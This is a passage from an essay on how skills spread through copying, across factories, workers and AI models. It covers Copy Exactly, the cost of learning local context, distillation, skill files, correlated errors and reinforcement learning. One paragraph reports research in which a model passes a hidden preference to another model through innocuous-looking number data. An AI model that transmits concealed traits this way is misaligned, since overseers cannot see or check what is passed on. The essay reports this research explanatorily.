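Copying factories exactly also makes improvement harder. An engineer who finds a better setting can't simply use it, because the factories have to change together to remain copies. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, used a mathematical model to show why a firm might accept this. Changing a process may eventually improve it, but it also makes some of what the workers have learned about it out of date. While workers are still learning to run a factory at full volume, the firm can be better off leaving the process alone.

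Intel still had to train people, and staff from receiving factories worked for a time at the development site. Copying the machines without the working routines would probably have gone badly, as it did at the Tangshan steel plant, where staff with modern Soviet equipment produced an enormous amount of scrap. A copy of a model's weights is more complete than a copy of a factory can be, because it includes the working habits as well as the equipment.

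Intel's Copy Exactly method could help only after engineers had got a process working in one place. The company planned to sell chips made with its 10-nanometre process in 2016 but couldn't make them in large volumes until 2019.

### What a newcomer doesn't know about the building

An expert who changes employer has to learn how the new place works. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR measured how much this matters in software by giving outside contractors real jobs from its own code. The contractors were experienced programmers, but they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code.

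METR used only a few jobs, so the exact range is uncertain, but the difference is large enough to show that local context can matter more than moderate differences in general skill. METR also concluded that its estimates of what AI could do were better compared with a contractor's work than with a maintainer's.

In a separate METR experiment in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and they took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. METR considered several explanations, including that the tools lacked the developers' years of unwritten knowledge about their projects. Those early-2025 tools are now far out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current ones. But a better model still doesn't automatically have that unwritten knowledge, such as why a team rejected an obvious design three years ago.

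A model can acquire some local context easily, because it can read an entire codebase and its history much faster than a person can. But if the team never recorded the reasons for its decisions, or if its documents describe how the work should happen rather than how it actually happens (as Xerox found), the model has to ask people or learn from its mistakes.

Copying changes who has to pay for this learning. Let *c* be the time it takes to learn one site. With people, every worker has to learn it:

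total learning time = *c* × number of workers.

With copies, one instance can learn the site and pass on its records to the others:

total learning time = *c* × number of sites.

Suppose *c* is three months. A company with 1,000 new engineers spread over 100 codebases needs 3,000 months of learning, and more whenever somebody leaves. Copies of an AI model would need 300 months in total, and could finish in three months by studying all 100 codebases at once. The saving disappears if every worker has a different job, and the learning starts again when the site changes. Patel anticipates some of this, expecting firms to give their AI workers detailed knowledge of every system they rely on and to spread the cost over thousands of copies.

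The records have to be complete for this to work, as Liu found with chains of AI agents.

Some of an agent's skill may also lie outside its weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into its model, its reusable materials (such as memories, instructions and tools), and the software that organises its work, called the harness. The harness controls, for instance, when the agent runs a test or tries again after an error. The same model can behave very differently in another harness, so copying only the weights may leave some know-how behind, but the other parts are also computer files and can be copied too.

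Luo and colleagues illustrate how little of an agent's experience is useful elsewhere with the example of a coding agent that has to make a program work with a new version of a library. The agent replaces an outdated command everywhere, breaks something, undoes the change, and then writes a small adapter that keeps the old behaviour. An agent working on a different program can't use the adapter, but it could learn to try a limited change first and run all the tests. Someone has to extract that lesson from the rest of the record.

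### Models that can't share weights

Weights can be copied or averaged only between models with the same internal design. A large model's weights don't work in a small one, and one company's weights don't work in another company's model if the designs differ. A developer that changes its design can't simply copy the old weights into the new model either. Copying therefore spreads skill far more easily between instances of a model than between generations, although the developer can reuse the training data.

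The usual alternative is distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. If the teacher gives answer *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, training reduces

loss = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ.

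The probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers contain useful information. A good image classifier might assign a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of showing a rubbish truck and a far smaller chance of showing a carrot. A student model trained on these probabilities can learn that a BMW looks more like a rubbish truck than a carrot, which it can't learn from the label "BMW" alone. Companies usually sell access to a model's text rather than its full probabilities, so an outside student model has to learn from sentences, as people do.

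Distillation can even pass on traits that nobody can see in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favor owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favor owls, but generally only if both models started from the same base model. Hidden traits seem to pass most easily between models that are already nearly copies of each other.

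A skill can also be written down in a skill file, a document of instructions that a model reads before it starts work. *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) tested how much of a strong model's advantage such a file can give a weaker one. Both models attempted the same tasks, and an AI analyst, which in some pairs was the strong model itself, compared what they did. The analyst saw only what the models did, not an answer key. It noted where the weaker model should have acted differently and which habits it should keep. Another step combined these lessons into a single document.

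They measured success as

share of gap closed = (student with file − student alone) / (teacher − student alone).

On a test of spreadsheet editing, a small OpenAI model scored 25.3% alone and 73.3% with a file based on 99 tasks. Its teacher scored 79.3%, so the file closed 89% of the gap between them. Across spreadsheets, household tasks in a text-based game, and chess puzzles, the files closed between 75% and 95% of the gap. For another teacher-student pair, writing the spreadsheet file cost $3.28.

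This is codification again, and it requires sending very little information. If each sentence carries 100 bits, a file of 200 sentences would contain 20,000 bits, roughly a billionth of the number needed to copy a trillion weights at 16 bits each. The file could still make a large difference because the student already had nearly all the ability it needed.

The experiment also shows the effect of mismatched salience. Files based only on the teacher's attempts closed 55% of the gap for one student and 71% for another, while files based only on the student's attempts closed 38% and 45%. Files based on a comparison of the two closed 85% and 89%. An analyst who sees only an expert at work doesn't know which steps the learner would miss. The breast-cell laboratories had the same problem until scientists from both laboratories processed tissue side by side.

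The spreadsheet and household tests favoured written instructions, because Yuan and colleagues had strengthened the teachers with their own skill file. The analyst never saw that file, but part of the advantage it had to explain had already been put into words. The experiment's description mentions no such file for the chess teachers, and written instructions still closed 75% and 88% of the gap in chess.

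Training the student directly on the teacher's attempts raised its scores more slowly than the file did, but sometimes raised them higher in the end. On spreadsheets, one pass through the training material raised the student's score to at most 55.5%, and four more passes raised it to at most 72.3%, while the file reached 75.5% in the same comparison. On the household tasks, repeated training reached 86.6% and the file reached 82.5%.

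A file can't give the student model abilities the model lacks. Yuan and colleagues say their method passes on only what someone can express as instructions and the student can carry out. A chess player can follow an instruction to check the opponent's replies before moving, but no instruction will make the player calculate five moves further ahead. Skill transfer between unlike models therefore has some of the same limits as human teaching.

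### The same mistake a million times

Identical copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three human reviewers each independently miss a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. All three will miss it only once in a thousand cases (0.1³ = 0.001). If three copies of a model also have a 10% miss rate but always miss the same flaws, they will together miss one flaw in ten, the same as a single copy. Real copies fall in between, because their answers are partly random and they may have read different documents.

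Even different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies built them. Copies of a single model should make the same errors at least as often.

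Human teaching also introduces many errors, but they vary from person to person. Learners in Thompson and colleagues' sorting experiment could pick out the best method because people had tried different ones. A firm that staffed every post with the same model would have fewer methods to choose from. Patel expects millions of copies to produce new ideas through experiments and lucky mistakes. For that to happen, the firm would have to let the copies differ, for instance by giving them different information or training.

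A firm could check the work with a different company's model, whose errors would be at least partly independent. The two models couldn't share weights, though, so the firm would lose some of the benefit of copying. But correcting a mistake that all the copies share can be much quicker than retraining a profession, because once the developer has found the mistake and trained it out, every instance can have the correction the same day.

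### How the first model gets the skill

A company can copy a skill only after a model has learned it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the outside world limits how fast models can acquire some skills. A self-driving car has to learn partly from real roads, and its developers can't let it drive widely until it is safe. Each improvement allows somewhat more driving, which provides the data for the next improvement. This loop has taken more than two decades, though copying the resulting model to every car is quick.

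Patel raised a different problem later in 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. After spending about 100 hours on AI tools for producing a podcast, Patel found that the models didn't improve with experience as a human assistant would. A user could rewrite the instructions but couldn't coach the model. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending the student away at the first mistake, and having the next student play from written notes.

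The comparison fits skills that depend on practice, but Yuan and colleagues' skill files show that notes can work better than it suggests if the next student is already a competent player. Patel also thought that copying would become far more powerful if models could learn on the job, because a model could then combine what its copies had learned in every job.

Models can learn some skills without a human teacher or human examples. Silver and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. At an hour per game, a person would need about 560 years of continuous play to complete that many. The program needed far more practice than a human master,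 but it could finish in three days because the computer could score each finished game immediately.

Developers now use a similar method, reinforcement learning, to train models in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the proof or runs the code, and training makes successful approaches more likely. According to METR's November 2026 results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the best models in March 2025 could complete about half of the software tasks that took a skilled person an hour. Public models can now complete about half of a set of new, harder tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours and have checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

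METR measured what the models could do, not how they learned it, and the models had trained on enormous amounts of human writing. But they didn't have a teacher correcting their work for years, so the results are strong evidence that apprenticeship isn't the only way to reach a high level of skill. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which counts against the idea that practice helps only where a computer can check the answer.

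Patel has since changed position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. The forecast for AI research is well supported, since much of that work is writing code and running experiments on computers. The forecast for every field depends more on how well AI's skill carries over to work where results arrive slowly.

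A proof checker may check a proof within a minute, which allows more than 1,000 attempts a day, one after another. Testing whether a drug lengthens a worm's life takes about three weeks, so a laboratory can run only 17 tests a year if each builds on the last. A thousand copies of a model could plan a thousand tests at once and share all the results, given enough worms and equipment. They would learn much more from each round of tests than one scientist could, but each round would still take about three weeks.
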